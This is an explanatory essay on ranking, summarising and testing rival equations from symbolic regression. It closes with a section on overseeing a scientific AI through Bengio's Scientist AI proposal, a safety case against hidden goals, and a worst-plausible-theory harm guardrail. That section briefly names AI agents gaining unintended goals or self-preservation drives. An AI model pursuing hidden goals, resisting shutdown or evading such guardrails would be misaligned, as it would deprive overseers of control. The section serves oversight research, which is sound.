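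In practice, an engineer who sizes a pipe needs one number, and a simulation needs one formula to run. Averaging many models can also produce predictions, which may be better than those of any single model. Breiman cites a study of toxic chemicals in which averaged regression models, each using four of 15 variables, predicted significantly better than the best single four-variable model. But an average of many equations has no simple form that a physicist could compare with a theory.

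Choosing one equation can also be sensible. Norton describes how scientists in a young field adopt hypotheses before they have enough evidence for them, because they need something to reason from. They must later find independent support for each hypothesis or give it up. An equation that a program ranks first can serve as such a hypothesis if researchers present it as provisional.

These reasons justify recommending one equation, but not withholding the others. The chemist could recommend kAB for equal mixtures and add that kA² and kB² fit the same measurements. This would take only a sentence, and the manager would then know not to halve A based on the formula alone.

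## How can a whole set of equations be shown to people?

Most searches leave far too many formulas to report in a sentence, as a chemist could with three rate laws. For the chronometer data, 39 forms fall within a tolerance just wide enough to include the Friedmann equation, and a program that stores every formula it tries can easily accumulate 100,000. Someone has to condense such a set before a cosmologist or an engineer can use it, and careless condensing can mislead readers as badly as reporting a single equation.

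### Merging near-copies

An analyst can shorten the list by grouping formulas that make almost the same predictions. The analyst starts with the highest-ranked formula and groups it with every other formula whose predictions stay within a chosen distance of its own over a chosen range. The analyst then does the same with the highest-ranked formula still ungrouped, until every formula is in a group.

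Which equations are grouped together depends on the distance allowed within a group and the range over which the equations are compared. Between redshifts of 0 and 2, the expansion rates given by θ₀x² and θ₀x^2.03 differ by at most about 1%, a twentieth of the typical measurement error. If the distance is 2%, these two share a group, but the exponential, which differs from θ₀x² by up to 17%, is left out. If the distance is a full measurement error of 20%, the exponential and the Friedmann equation join the group too, and readers can no longer see that the equations are rivals. Comparing the formulas up to a redshift of 5 would separate them again. The range should therefore cover every condition in which readers might use the formula, even where nobody has measured.

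The natural representative of each group is its most probable member, though one can also show the member nearest the median, as in the study of travel between towns. *rEGGression* (de França and Kronberger, 2025) mentions an earlier method that searches directly for rival formulas, returning several that behave alike on the training data but differently outside it.

### Turning scores into weights

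Readers also need to know how the forms compare. A form that is ΔL nats behind the top-ranked form has a relative weight of exp(−ΔL). In the chronometer ranking by Bartlett and colleagues, the second form is 18.70 − 16.39 = 2.31 nats behind, so its weight is exp(−2.31) = 0.10. The last column below repeats the calculation without the penalty on form, counting only the remaining errors and the constants.

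| Rank | Form of H² | Total (nats) | Relative weight | Weight without the penalty on form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | θ₀x² | 16.39 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | θ₀^(x^θ₁) | 18.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | θ₀θ₁^(−x) | 20.08 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 4 | θ₀x^θ₁ | 20.36 | 0.019 | 0.08 |
| 5 | x²(θ₀ + x) | 20.60 | 0.015 | 1.00 |
| 39 | θ₀ + θ₁x³ (Friedmann) | 23.51 | 0.0008 | 0.86 |

The laws ranked 1 and 4 are nearly identical, with exponents of 2 and 2.03, and the law ranked 5 is a third version of the same curve. Their weights add up to 1.03. Adding weights generally favours laws that happen to have many close variants, but here the variants contribute only 3%.

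The last column is a poor basis for ranking, because without a penalty on form, a great many long formulas not in the table would also rank higher. But it shows that the Friedmann equation's weight of 0.0008 is low almost entirely because its formula is long, which readers couldn't tell from the weight alone.

### Plotting the spread of predictions

Plotting the equations lets readers compare them without working through the algebra. Bartlett and colleagues draw the 150 leading forms as curves over the data, coloured by description length, and add a panel showing each curve's difference from the Friedmann equation. The curves nearly coincide up to a redshift of about 1 and then spread apart. A drawback is that many nearly identical curves draw more attention than a single distinct one, however they are coloured.

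Bartlett and colleagues also suggest averaging the predictions of all the forms, each weighted by exp(−L). This works well where the forms agree. At a redshift of 5, far beyond the data, the five leading forms give expansion rates of about 374, 470, 1,260, 382 and 374 kilometres per second per megaparsec. Their weighted average is about 400, which none of them predicts. A band from 374 to 470 contains 98% of the weight but leaves out the exponential form, which gives 1,260. An average and a band are useful to an engineer who needs a number and a margin, but separate curves are needed to show a physicist which laws are still possible.

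A band can also come from a single formula. Reuter and Olivetti de Franca describe conformal prediction, which does not assume the noise follows a bell curve. The analyst fits a formula to part of the data and makes the band wide enough to cover the required share of the rest. A 95% band needs at least 19 held-back points, which would leave only 13 of the 32 chronometers for the fit. The method guarantees its coverage only for new data of the same kind as the old, so it could not give a trustworthy band at a redshift of 5.

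### Reporting the probability of a property

Readers often care more about a feature of the law than about its formula. The analyst can then add up the weights of all the equations that share the feature, as Desmond did for the behaviour of galaxies at low accelerations.

Suppose a cosmologist asks whether the expansion rate eventually grows like a power of x or faster than any power. Among the five leading forms, those ranked 1, 4 and 5 grow like powers and hold 89% of the weight, while those ranked 2 and 3 grow faster and hold 11%. If we include the Friedmann equation and drop the penalty on form, the split becomes 94% to 6%, even though the weights of some individual forms change by a factor of 50 or more. So the prior can affect the answer to such a question less than it affects the ranking of the formulas.

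It can still be wrong, as it was for the simulated galaxies. The data do not cover the growth of the expansion rate at very high redshift, so the 89% reflects which short formulas happen to fit at low redshift and is not a measurement of that growth.

### The chronometer ranking on one page

With these pieces, the ranking fits on a page. The table below has one row for each family of near-copies and includes the standard law whatever its rank. The expansion rates come from the published constants, which are rounded, so the rates in the second and third rows are uncertain by a few per cent.

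| Family | Ranks | Relative weight | Rate at z = 1 | Rate at z = 2 | Rate at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square of x, or nearly | 1, 4, 5 | 1.03 | 125 | 187–189 | 374–382 |
| θ₀^(x^θ₁) | 2 | 0.10 | 125 | 196 | 470 |
| Exponential | 3 | 0.025 | 121 | 218 | 1,260 |
| Friedmann equation | 39 | 0.0008 | 123 | 208 | 570 |

The table needs a few accompanying sentences that give the number, range and precision of the measurements, list which formulas the search covered, and explain the penalty on long formulas. They should also make clear that the column for z = 5 is extrapolation, that another 33 forms rank between the fifth and the 39th, and that the Friedmann equation is the only one of the four with an established theory behind it.

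The page looks very different at other tolerances.

| Tolerance (nats) | Forms in the set | Families | Leading form's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 91% |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 87% |
| 7.12 | 39 | 3 or more, plus the Friedmann equation | between 61% and 84% |

The last share is a range because Bartlett and colleagues' table does not list the scores for ranks 6 to 38. Each of the forms at those ranks must have a weight between 0.0008 and 0.015, which gives the ends of the range.

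At a tolerance of one nat, the summary would report a single law with 100% of the weight, which would look like a discovery. Raising the tolerance from three nats to four doubles the number of forms and adds the exponential, which gives by far the highest rate at a redshift of 5. Percentages are especially misleading because every form's share shrinks whenever the analyst admits another. Weights relative to the leading form avoid this problem, since the second form has a tenth of the leader's weight at any tolerance that includes it.

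### Software for exploring a set

De França and Kronberger's program, rEGGression, lets readers ask their own questions about a set of equations, whereas a printed page covers only the questions its author expected. It can load the whole history of a search instead of only the Pareto front, and it can combine the results of different programs, including PySR and Operon. It stores the formulas in an e-graph, which keeps rewritten forms of the same equation together.

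In one example, a search for a battery capacity formula evaluated 100,000 expressions and produced a 200-megabyte file, which the user explores by typing short commands. One command lists the best formulas, ranked by fit or description length, within limits on size or number of constants. Another shows the parts of a formula with their scores, so the user can check whether one part does nearly as well as the whole.

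The program's most distinctive feature is searching by pattern. A user can ask for the best formulas that contain a sine of anything, or for the best that contain none. Someone who expects a damped oscillation can look for an exponential multiplied by a cosine. The program can also count patterns. In the battery example, some term plus the sine of a shifted first variable appeared in only 30 expressions. High counts need careful interpretation, because a search that builds new formulas from old ones will repeat whatever did well early on. The command that counts common patterns also treats a + (b + c) and (a + b) + c as different.

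Users can also enter their own formulas, and the program fits the constants and scores the results. De França and Kronberger noticed two promising parts in the leading battery formulas, joined them by hand, and got a better fit than either part gave alone. A cosmologist could use the same command to add the Friedmann equation to a set in which the search had missed it. For some formulas, the fit depends heavily on the starting values, so the program lets users repeat it. Repeated fits of one battery formula gave error scores from 1.6 million to 2.9 million.

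rEGGression has no graphs, and its patterns concern how a formula is written. A user can exclude exponentials, but cannot ask for every formula that levels off at large x. None of its commands groups near-copies such as x² and x^2.03 or adds up the probability of a property. De França and Kronberger plan to add filters for features such as units and whether a formula always increases. Other packages do offer graphics. HeuristicLab, for example, draws each formula as a tree that the user can prune to test a simpler version, but it covers only the final population of its own search.

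Decision trees have better displays. *TimberTrek* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that draws a whole Rashomon set as a sunburst, a disc of concentric rings. The innermost ring contains the trees' first questions, the next ring their second questions, and so on. A question's segment is wider if more trees use it at that point. Clicking on a segment restricts the display to the trees below it, and clicking on a tree opens it in a window, so users can compare several side by side. They can also bookmark a tree with a note on why they chose it.

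Wang and colleagues illustrate the tool with 1,365 trees that predict reoffending from the COMPAS records. More than half of the trees begin with prior crimes, and a search finds none that omits them. Another search finds 33 trees that use neither age nor sex. An analyst with only the best tree could not have learned these facts. The analyst here is fictional, and Wang and colleagues report no test with users.

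A sunburst would suit equations less well than decision trees. The first question in a decision tree divides the people into two groups, but the operator at the top of a formula's tree often depends on how the formula is written. For example, θ₀x + θ₁x² has a plus sign at the top, while the same function written as x(θ₀ + θ₁x) has a multiplication sign. The display would scatter versions of one law around the disc unless a program merged them first. The width of a segment would also have to represent weight instead of the number of formulas, or a family with many near-copies would look more probable than it is.

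A scatter plot avoids the problem of notation. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) plots each decision tree as a dot, with two measures of performance as the axes and a third as the colour. With accuracy on new data along one axis and the number of leaves as the colour, users can see that some small trees do as well as large ones. For equations, the axes could be the predictions at two redshifts and the colour the description length, so that near-copies would cluster together, apart from their rivals. A second mode fills the space between the dots with interpolated colours, which would be risky for equations because there may be no formula between two dots. Five experts tried the tool and liked it, though their most common complaint was that dots overlapped. Jin did not measure whether the tool helped them choose better models.

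### Do alternatives improve people's judgement?

A few experiments have tested what people do when they see more than one model. In those described here, participants judged hotel reviews, incomes or the fairness of a decision. None of these experiments used equations, so the results are at best suggestive for a physicist choosing between laws.

The most relevant comes from Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*. They asked 178 people to decide which of 20 hotel reviews were genuine and which were fakes by people who had never stayed there. Everyone saw the same predictions from an AI model, which was wrong about eight of the reviews. Reingold and colleagues divided the participants at random into four groups of about 45:

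- one saw only the predictions;
- one also saw the words in the review that supported each prediction;
- one saw those words, and then the opposite prediction of a second model with the words that supported it;
- one saw the words for and against the prediction, all from the first model.

Over-reliance was the share of the AI's eight wrong predictions that a person accepted. It was significantly lower with a dissenting model than with a single explanation (p < 0.001). It was also lower than in the group that saw both sides from one model (p = 0.009), so the extra information alone does not explain the effect. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

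If people rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions but still got the same number of reviews right, they must also have rejected more of its correct ones. A follow-up with 45 people who had no AI supports this. Reingold and colleagues measured agreement with the AI on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The unaided group scored 0.12, the group with a dissenting model scored about the same, and the group with a single explanation scored 0.34. Dissent seems to have made people rely more on their own judgement. This didn't lower accuracy here because people alone judged about 61% of these reviews correctly and the AI about 60%. If the AI were much better than its users, the same effect could make decisions worse.

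In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 participants advice from one, three or five decision trees. The trees came from a Rashomon set, and each was exactly 70% accurate on the test cases. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered once alone, then again after seeing the trees' predictions and reasons.

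Small panels improved accuracy compared with a single tree, but larger panels brought no further gain, although a majority of five would be right 84% of the time and a majority of three 78% if the trees erred independently. Trees that learned from the same data tend to share mistakes, and people do not simply count votes. When the trees largely agreed, participants relied on them too much. A single dissenting tree reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people.

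People may also over-rely on agreement among equations, which are not independent evidence when they are fitted to the same dataset. If ten formulas all have the same limit, it may come from the same noise or the same restriction on length, and a summary that reports their agreement should say so. The benefit of a lone dissenter suggests that showing a recommended equation with one or two real rivals might serve readers better than a long list, though only a test with equations could confirm it.

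In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) surveyed 358 adults in the United States about their attitudes to multiplicity. Each read about one of eight uses of AI, such as detecting tumours or choosing whom to audit for tax, and rated its fairness. They then learned that a second, equally good model would decide some cases differently, and rated it again. The average rating did not change significantly (p = 0.703). Of the ratings that made up this average, those of the outcomes fell by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale, and those of whether it was appropriate to use the AI rose by 0.13.

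The participants did care about what happens when models disagree. When they chose between pairs of remedies, they picked a human expert in 79.5% of the pairs that included one, and a random choice in only 27.9% of the pairs that included it. They also disliked ignoring the other model and keeping the original model's decision. So disclosure need not destroy confidence in a system, and people may expect it. But these were lay people judging hypothetical decisions about individuals, and their favourite remedy would be of limited help with equations. An expert choosing between θ₀x² and an exponential can use theory and experience, but has no better measurements than the program had.

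Forecasts resemble equations more closely, because rival forecasts, like rival laws, agree at first and then diverge. Designers usually condense them to a band. *Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations*, a 2021 survey, examined 48 forecast charts that conveyed uncertainty and found that 29 used intervals, 14 compared models or scenarios, and five relied on text. *Striking a Balance* (2024) is about how combined forecasts affect people's judgement. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) is about climate charts that give several forecasts different weights, which are the nearest counterpart to a weighted set of equations. Even these charts address only part of the problem, since a reader can compare two forecast curves without asking what mechanism produced them.

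A direct test would be easy to set up. Researchers could give engineers or physicists the same measurements with the leading formula, a short table of weighted families, or the full ranking. They could then ask for a prediction inside the measured range, a prediction outside it, and a judgement about the mechanism, and have people state their confidence in each answer. If the table works, confidence should stay high for the first question and fall for the other two. If confidence falls for all three, the table has only made people doubtful, as the dissenting model may have done with the hotel reviews.

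### What can go wrong

Too many alternatives can overwhelm people, as the confusion in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment suggests. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) also warns that conflicting explanations from equally good models can undermine trust, for instance by confusing clinicians. Grouping near-copies, such as x^2.03 with x², gives readers much less to take in, and they lose almost nothing. Cutting the list at a fixed length is riskier. The first five chronometer forms, for example, include three versions of one curve and leave out the standard law.

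A list can also create false balance. Readers may take four rows of equal height for four comparable candidates, although the first has ten times the weight of the second and 40 times that of the third. Printing the weights corrects this but can create the opposite error. At 0.0008, the Friedmann equation looks implausible, yet a cosmologist who takes general relativity into account has good reason to put it first. No single number can represent both a formula's score in a search and its standing in science, so the summary should give the weight in one column and a few words on theoretical support in another.

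The hardest error to prevent is mistaking the listed equations for all the possible ones. Weights that add up to 100% encourage this error because they seem to cover every possibility. For the real galaxies, for example, the leading form's 93% was only its share among formulas of up to nine nodes. A final row labelled "a law outside this search", with no weight because nobody can calculate one, would at least remind readers that the list may be incomplete.

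## Which new measurement would tell the remaining equations apart?

The chemist with three rate laws could tell them apart with one more test. Measurements of equal mixtures have already fixed the constant k. For 8 units of A and 2 of B, the three predictions differ by factors of four, so even a crude measurement would rule out at least two of the laws. For any Rashomon set, the next measurement should be made where the remaining equations disagree most, relative to the measurement error.

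Suppose two equations predict f₁ and f₂, one of them is true, and the measurement has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The measurement then adds on average

(f₁ − f₂)² / (2σ²) nats

of evidence for the true equation. Because the gap is squared, a measurement where the gap is ten times wider is worth 100 measurements with the same error where it is narrow.

### One distant measurement or many near ones

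Two equations that Bartlett and colleagues fitted to chronometer data show how large the effect can be: the top-ranked form, H² = 3883(1 + z)², and the Friedmann equation, H² = 3164 + 1482(1 + z)³. The table gives H in kilometres per second per megaparsec and assumes that the Friedmann equation is true and that every measurement has the typical error of 20%.

| Redshift z | H, top-ranked form | H, Friedmann | Gap divided by error | Evidence per measurement (nats) |
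|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.3 | 68.2 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 124.6 | 122.5 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 187.0 | 207.8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 249.3 | 313.0 | 1.02 | 0.52 |

One measurement at z = 3 provides as much evidence as about 143 at z = 1. The two equations' curves cross near z = 0.25 and z = 1.2 and differ by at most 4% in between. At high redshift, H grows like 1 + z in the first equation and like (1 + z)^1.5 in the second, so the gap keeps widening.

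The 143 near measurements would also be more vulnerable to bias. Their average would have a random error of 1.7%, about the size of the gap at z = 1. If the method of dating stars made every galaxy look 2% too old or too young, that bias would obscure the gap, and averaging would not remove it. The same bias would hardly matter where the gap is 20%.

The distant measurement still has to be precise. At 20% error it yields only 0.52 nats, or odds of 1.7 to 1. Reducing the error to 5% raises the yield 16-fold to 8.3 nats, which is more than the 7.12 nats by which the Friedmann equation trails the leading equation.

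Even then the Friedmann equation would not rank first. The second-ranked form, θ₀^(x^θ₁), predicts about 277 at z = 3, which is closer to the Friedmann value, so the same measurement would count against it by only about 3 nats, less than its 4.8-nat lead. A measurement that separates one pair of equations can therefore move a different rival into first place.

### Rules for choosing an experiment

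Statisticians worked on this problem long before programs could search for equations. Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues (2022), in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*, trace the first recorded rule to Hunter and Reiner in 1965. The experimenter fits both equations to the data so far and takes the next measurement at the x that maximises

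[f₁(x, θ̂₁) − f₂(x, θ̂₂)]²,

where θ̂₁ and θ̂₂ are the fitted constants. The experimenter then refits both equations and repeats the process. This rule considers only the raw gap. For the expansion rate between z = 0 and z = 3 it would choose z = 3, however poor the measurements there were. According to *Robust Discrimination Designs*, Fedorov and Pazman extended the rule in 1968 to errors that vary from point to point.

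Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, were concerned with research that aims to discover a mechanism, as distinct from research that only estimates an output. As Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, recount, they objected that Hunter and Reiner's rule ignores both the noise and the uncertainty in the fitted constants. Their own rule starts from the probability πᵢ of each equation. It looks for the measurement expected to cause the largest drop in the entropy −Σ πᵢ log πᵢ, which measures the uncertainty about which equation is right. The exact drop is hard to calculate, so they maximise an upper bound on it:

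D = ½ Σ πᵢπⱼ [ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²/(vᵢvⱼ) + (fᵢ − fⱼ)²(1/vᵢ + 1/vⱼ) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of equations. vᵢ = σ² + sᵢ², where sᵢ is the uncertainty in equation i's prediction that comes from the equation's constants.

The factor πᵢπⱼ makes the choice of experiment depend on the prior. If the top-ranked chronometer form and the Friedmann equation are equally probable, the factor is 0.25. At the published odds of 1,240 to 1, it is 0.0008, so the same measurement scores about 300 times lower. A program that took its probabilities from description length would therefore give low priority to testing the standard law of cosmology. A cosmologist who gives weight to general relativity should use different odds.

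Olofsson and colleagues also report objections to this rule. Meeter and colleagues thought it strange to maximise an upper bound on the gain when one could maximise a lower bound. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti pointed out in 1983 that the same observations, taken in a different order, lead to different probabilities. For two equations and one measured quantity, their alternative is to maximise

D = [2σ² + (f₁ − f₂)²] / (v₁ + v₂).

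D exceeds 1 only when the gap is larger than √(s₁² + s₂²), the combined uncertainty of the two predictions. If D is not clearly above 1 anywhere, the experimenter can stop, because no available measurement would separate the equations. At z = 1 the gap between the chronometer equations is 2.1. The published description length of the constant in the top-ranked equation implies an uncertainty of about 2.3% in its predictions, or 2.9 at this redshift. That alone is larger than the gap, so D is below 1 and, under this rule, the experimenter should not measure there.

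### Refitting before measuring the gap

A gap between two fitted curves can shrink once the rival's constants adjust to the new data. In 1975 Atkinson and Fedorov built this adjustment into the T-criterion. They assume that one equation, f₁, is true and plan a set of points xᵢ, with a share wᵢ of the measurements at each. The value of the plan is

T = min over θ₂ of Σ wᵢ [f₁(xᵢ) − f₂(xᵢ, θ₂)]².

Taking the minimum means using the constants that best fit the rival to the planned points. A T-optimal design is the plan with the largest T, so it makes the rival's best fit as poor as possible. Mogalle and colleagues note that such a design never needs more points than the number of constants in the rival plus one.

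The top-ranked chronometer form has one constant, so measurements at two redshifts are enough to test it. One redshift is not enough, because the constant can be adjusted to fit any single point. If the percentage error is the same everywhere from z = 0 to z = 3, and each gap is divided by its error, the best plan puts 43% of the measurements near z = 0.6 and 57% at z = 3. The refitted curve is then 13% too high at the first redshift and 13% too low at the second. Each measurement yields 0.22 nats, less than half the 0.52 in the table, where the constant stayed fixed. In practice, the 32 existing chronometers already constrain the low-redshift end of the curve, so all new measurements could be made at the high-redshift end.

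Refitting can also change which experiment is best. Before refitting, a measurement of today's expansion rate with a 2% error provides 9.2 nats of evidence against the top-ranked form, and a measurement at z = 3 with a 5% error provides 8.3. But the form's constant is uncertain enough to move towards the new value, so after a refit to the old and new data together, the measurement of today's rate provides only about 4.4 nats and the one at z = 3 provides 7.3.

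The weakness of the T-criterion is that the experimenter must assume in advance which equation is true and what its constants are. *Robust T-optimal discriminating designs* (2013) develops plans that are less sensitive to those assumed constants. *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* (2014) describes an extension to more than two equations, though one of them still serves as the reference.

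### Committees of equations

A program with many candidate equations can choose the next measurement by query by committee. It compares the predictions of several models that fit the data at every possible new point, then requests a measurement where they disagree most. The aim is, in effect, to shrink the Rashomon set. *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes* (2022) traces the idea to work by Seung and colleagues in 1992.

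Haut, Banzhaf and Punch (2023), in *Active Learning in Genetic Programming*, tested this on 35 known physics formulas. Their program starts with three random points and evolves a population of equations. It sorts the data into up to ten clusters and picks the equation that fits each cluster best, to form a committee that is both accurate and varied. It adds the point where the committee's predictions are most spread out, evolves the equations further, and repeats the process until one fits perfectly. The table gives the median number of points over 100 runs for some of the formulas, using the best-performing measure of disagreement.

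| Formula number | Random points | Points chosen by committee |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 453 | 192.5 |
| 7 | 88.5 | 35 |
| 27 | 30 | 15 |
| 39 | 10 | 9 |
| 9 | 120.5 | 160 |

The committee needed fewer points than random sampling for 25 formulas, the same number for eight and more for two. The large reductions were mostly for formulas that needed many points, and the median reduction was only 10%. Haut and colleagues had left out 65 of the 100 formulas in the collection, 37 because three points were enough and 28 because even 1,000 points generally gave only moderate results.

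Some of the benefit comes from spreading the data out. A method that ignored the equations and placed each new point far from the old ones did at least as well as random sampling for 27 of the 35 formulas.

Medina, Gangan and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning in Symbolic Regression with Physical Constraints*, used the equations on PySR's Pareto front as the committee. They recovered eight of 12 formulas from fewer points than the earlier program AI Feynman needed, although AI Feynman's numbers were published only to the nearest power of ten. Noise was a serious obstacle. For example, the program recovered the formula for the distance between two points at a noise level of 0.01 but not at 0.1.

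They also tried the method in the laboratory, growing the bacterium *Shewanella oneidensis* with 11 concentrations of lactate, its food, from 0 to 100 millimolar. The equations' predictions differed most between 0 and 20 millimolar, so they took the next 11 measurements in that range, and the equations became more accurate. The experiment shows that the method is workable, but not how much data it saves, because 11 more measurements elsewhere might have helped too.

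Newer programs apply the idea to differential equations, where the experimenter chooses the state from which a system starts. Larrañaga, Fasel and Brunton (2026), in *How Low Can You Go?*, give an example of why the start matters. Their oscillator obeys

ẋ₁ = μx₁ − x₂ − x₁(x₁² + x₂²),

with a similar equation for x₂. With μ = 1, the system settles onto a circle of radius 1, where the first and last terms cancel and leave ẋ₁ = −x₂, a plain rotation. As with the weight on a spring, only starts elsewhere reveal the missing terms. Larrañaga and colleagues fit many equations to random resamplings of the data and start the next run where the predictions vary most. In their simulations this recovered the governing equations from significantly fewer samples than random choice did.

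*LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose up to three sets of operators and PySR to fit a system of equations with each. The program simulates the candidates from various starting states and runs the experiment for which their predicted paths diverge most. If two predicted paths are a distance d apart, at least one must miss the observed path by d/2 or more. On a benchmark of simulated systems, the program recovered the right form for up to 70.8% of the component equations, compared with 20.1% for SINDy, a standard method that was given fixed data. The two methods also search for equations differently, so this comparison does not show how much the choice of experiments contributed.

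LLM-ACES is awkward for reducing a Rashomon set because it forms a new committee in every round from the latest candidates, so an equation from an earlier round may never undergo the test that would refute it. It also ignores candidates whose predictions become infinite, although those could be the easiest to rule out.

### What the next measurement may not settle

A committee can separate only the equations it contains, which exclude any that the search missed. Because measurements are chosen where the members disagree, a point where they all make the same wrong prediction will never be chosen. It would therefore be prudent to reserve part of the budget for points spread across the whole feasible range.

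The stopping rule matters for the same reason. Box and Hill's method continues experiments until one equation has a probability close to 1, which can happen even if every candidate is wrong. Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti instead discard any equation whose errors are larger than the known noise can explain. Olofsson and colleagues point out that this test can eliminate all the candidates, but the experimenter then at least learns that the search must start again.

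A measurement may separate two groups of equations without separating the equations within each group. This is acceptable if each group contains only near-copies, such as θ₀x² and θ₀x^2.03, but not if a group contains rival mechanisms. Merging near-copies before summing over pairs of equations keeps a large group of them from dominating the sum.

Some of the most informative experiments are impossible or unsafe. At z = 3 the universe was only about two billion years old, and few galaxies had gone long enough without forming stars to serve as chronometers. Bartlett and colleagues suggest using other kinds of high-redshift data. In a chemical plant, the mixture that best separates two rate laws might overheat the reactor. *ALDER* (2026) presents a program that selects experiments within limits on feasibility, cost and safety, and then validates the revised equations independently. If such limits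 leave two rival equations unresolved, a report should name the experiment that would have decided between them.

Refitting the constants can also bring equations back into agreement after a measurement has separated them. Suppose astronomers measured H = 313 at z = 3. Refitting the fourth-ranked chronometer form, θ₀x^θ₁, could raise its exponent from 2.03 to about 2.53. The form would then match the Friedmann equation exactly at z = 0.5 and z = 3 and stay within 15% of it from z = 0.1 to z = 3, a difference too small for any single chronometer with a 20% error to detect. The next measurement would have to be made at a different redshift, and the best redshift can be calculated only after the refit.

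## What would a set of theories add to the oversight of a scientific AI?

Sometimes a decision cannot wait for the measurement that would distinguish between the remaining equations. A plant manager may have to approve a change today while several rate laws still fit the data. The manager is then an overseer, meaning a person or body that must decide whether to accept or act on what an AI system reports. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would keep a probability distribution over theories instead of committing to one. Bengio and others have also analysed a cautious rule that uses such a distribution to judge an action by the highest harm estimate among the sufficiently plausible theories.

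### The Scientist AI proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the design at length. It starts from a worry about AI agents, which act to achieve goals. Training with rewards can give an agent unintended goals, and training on human text can teach it to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. The Scientist AI would have no goals of its own and would only answer questions with probabilities.

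It has two parts. A world model generates theories, written as statements about causes and effects, and weights each by its posterior probability. As with equations, the prior favours short theories, and each extra bit of length halves it. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

P(harm | action, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory).

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one predicts that an action will certainly cause harm and the other predicts no harm. Averaging their predictions gives a 0.5 probability of harm, which would alert an overseer. But ordinary training can produce a system that relies entirely on the theory that predicts no harm, because that theory alone fits the data as well as both together.

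Scientists could use the system to generate theories and choose experiments. It could also serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's proposed action when the predicted risk is too high.

In July 2026 LawZero, the non-profit organisation through which Bengio pursues this research, released a formal safety case. Its authors, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address the danger that the predictor itself might develop hidden goals. They would label most training text as "someone claimed X", so that the system has to infer whether X is true. They would also never reward the system for what happens after people see its answers. Under stated conditions they prove that

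P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the factor by which training could raise that share. R is argued to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and C is argued to be small because training never rewards such answers for their effects. Both arguments are based on the system's design, not on measurements of a trained system.

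The safety case does not cover errors caused by too little data, nor does it establish whether the posterior accounts for the relevant dangers. A predictor with no hidden goals could therefore still underestimate a risk, and rival theories matter to an overseer in such cases.

### Judging by the worst plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members hold different theories that fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' harm estimates, the other estimates can outweigh the correct one. If it acts on the highest estimate instead, it cannot underestimate the risk. But a single far-fetched theory could then block any action, so the paper's cautious rule counts only theories with enough posterior probability.

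In an invented example, an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes heating a reactor beyond the measured range. "Harm" here means that the reactor overheats. Three rate laws fit the existing measurements.

| Rate law | Posterior probability | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Quadratic | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Exponential | 0.01 | 0.5 |

The risk that the overseer sees depends on the rule for combining them.

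| Rule | Estimated probability of harm |
|---|---|
| Best theory alone | 0.001 |
| Average weighted by posterior | 0.0077 |
| Worst case among theories within a factor of 20 of the best | 0.02 |
| Worst case among theories within a factor of 100 of the best | 0.5 |

If the plant forbids any action with more than a 1% chance of harm, the heating is allowed under the best theory's estimate and under the average, but not under either worst case. The exponential law contributes 0.005 of the 0.0077 average, although its probability is only 1%.

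The worst case is the highest harm estimate in a Rashomon set. A factor of 20 corresponds to a tolerance of 3 nats, and a factor of 100 to 4.6 nats. The exponential law is 4.5 nats behind the linear one, so it is outside the set at a tolerance of 3 nats and just inside it at 4.6.

The published rule defines plausibility a little differently. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if

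P(theory | data) ≥ α × (total posterior of this theory and all those ranked above it).

The quadratic law has 0.09 of a total of 0.99, or about 9%, and the exponential law has 1% of the full total. With α = 0.05, the rule keeps the linear and quadratic laws and gives 0.02. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three and gives 0.5.

### The bound and its assumptions

The rule comes with a guarantee. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ

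P(harm) under the true theory ≤ highest P(harm) among the theories kept,

for every action and at every stage of data collection.

The proof limits how far the posterior probability of the true theory can fall. Suppose a coin is fair and the only rival theory gives heads a probability of 0.9. Both theories start at 0.5, so the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior starts at 2. One toss changes it to 2.8 if the coin lands heads and 1.2 if it lands tails, which average to 2. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show that this reciprocal never grows on average, whatever the rivals are. By Ville's inequality, a positive quantity with that property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never drops below δ times its prior. In that case, if α is smaller than that product, the rule always keeps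 the true theory, and the highest estimate is at least as high as the true one.

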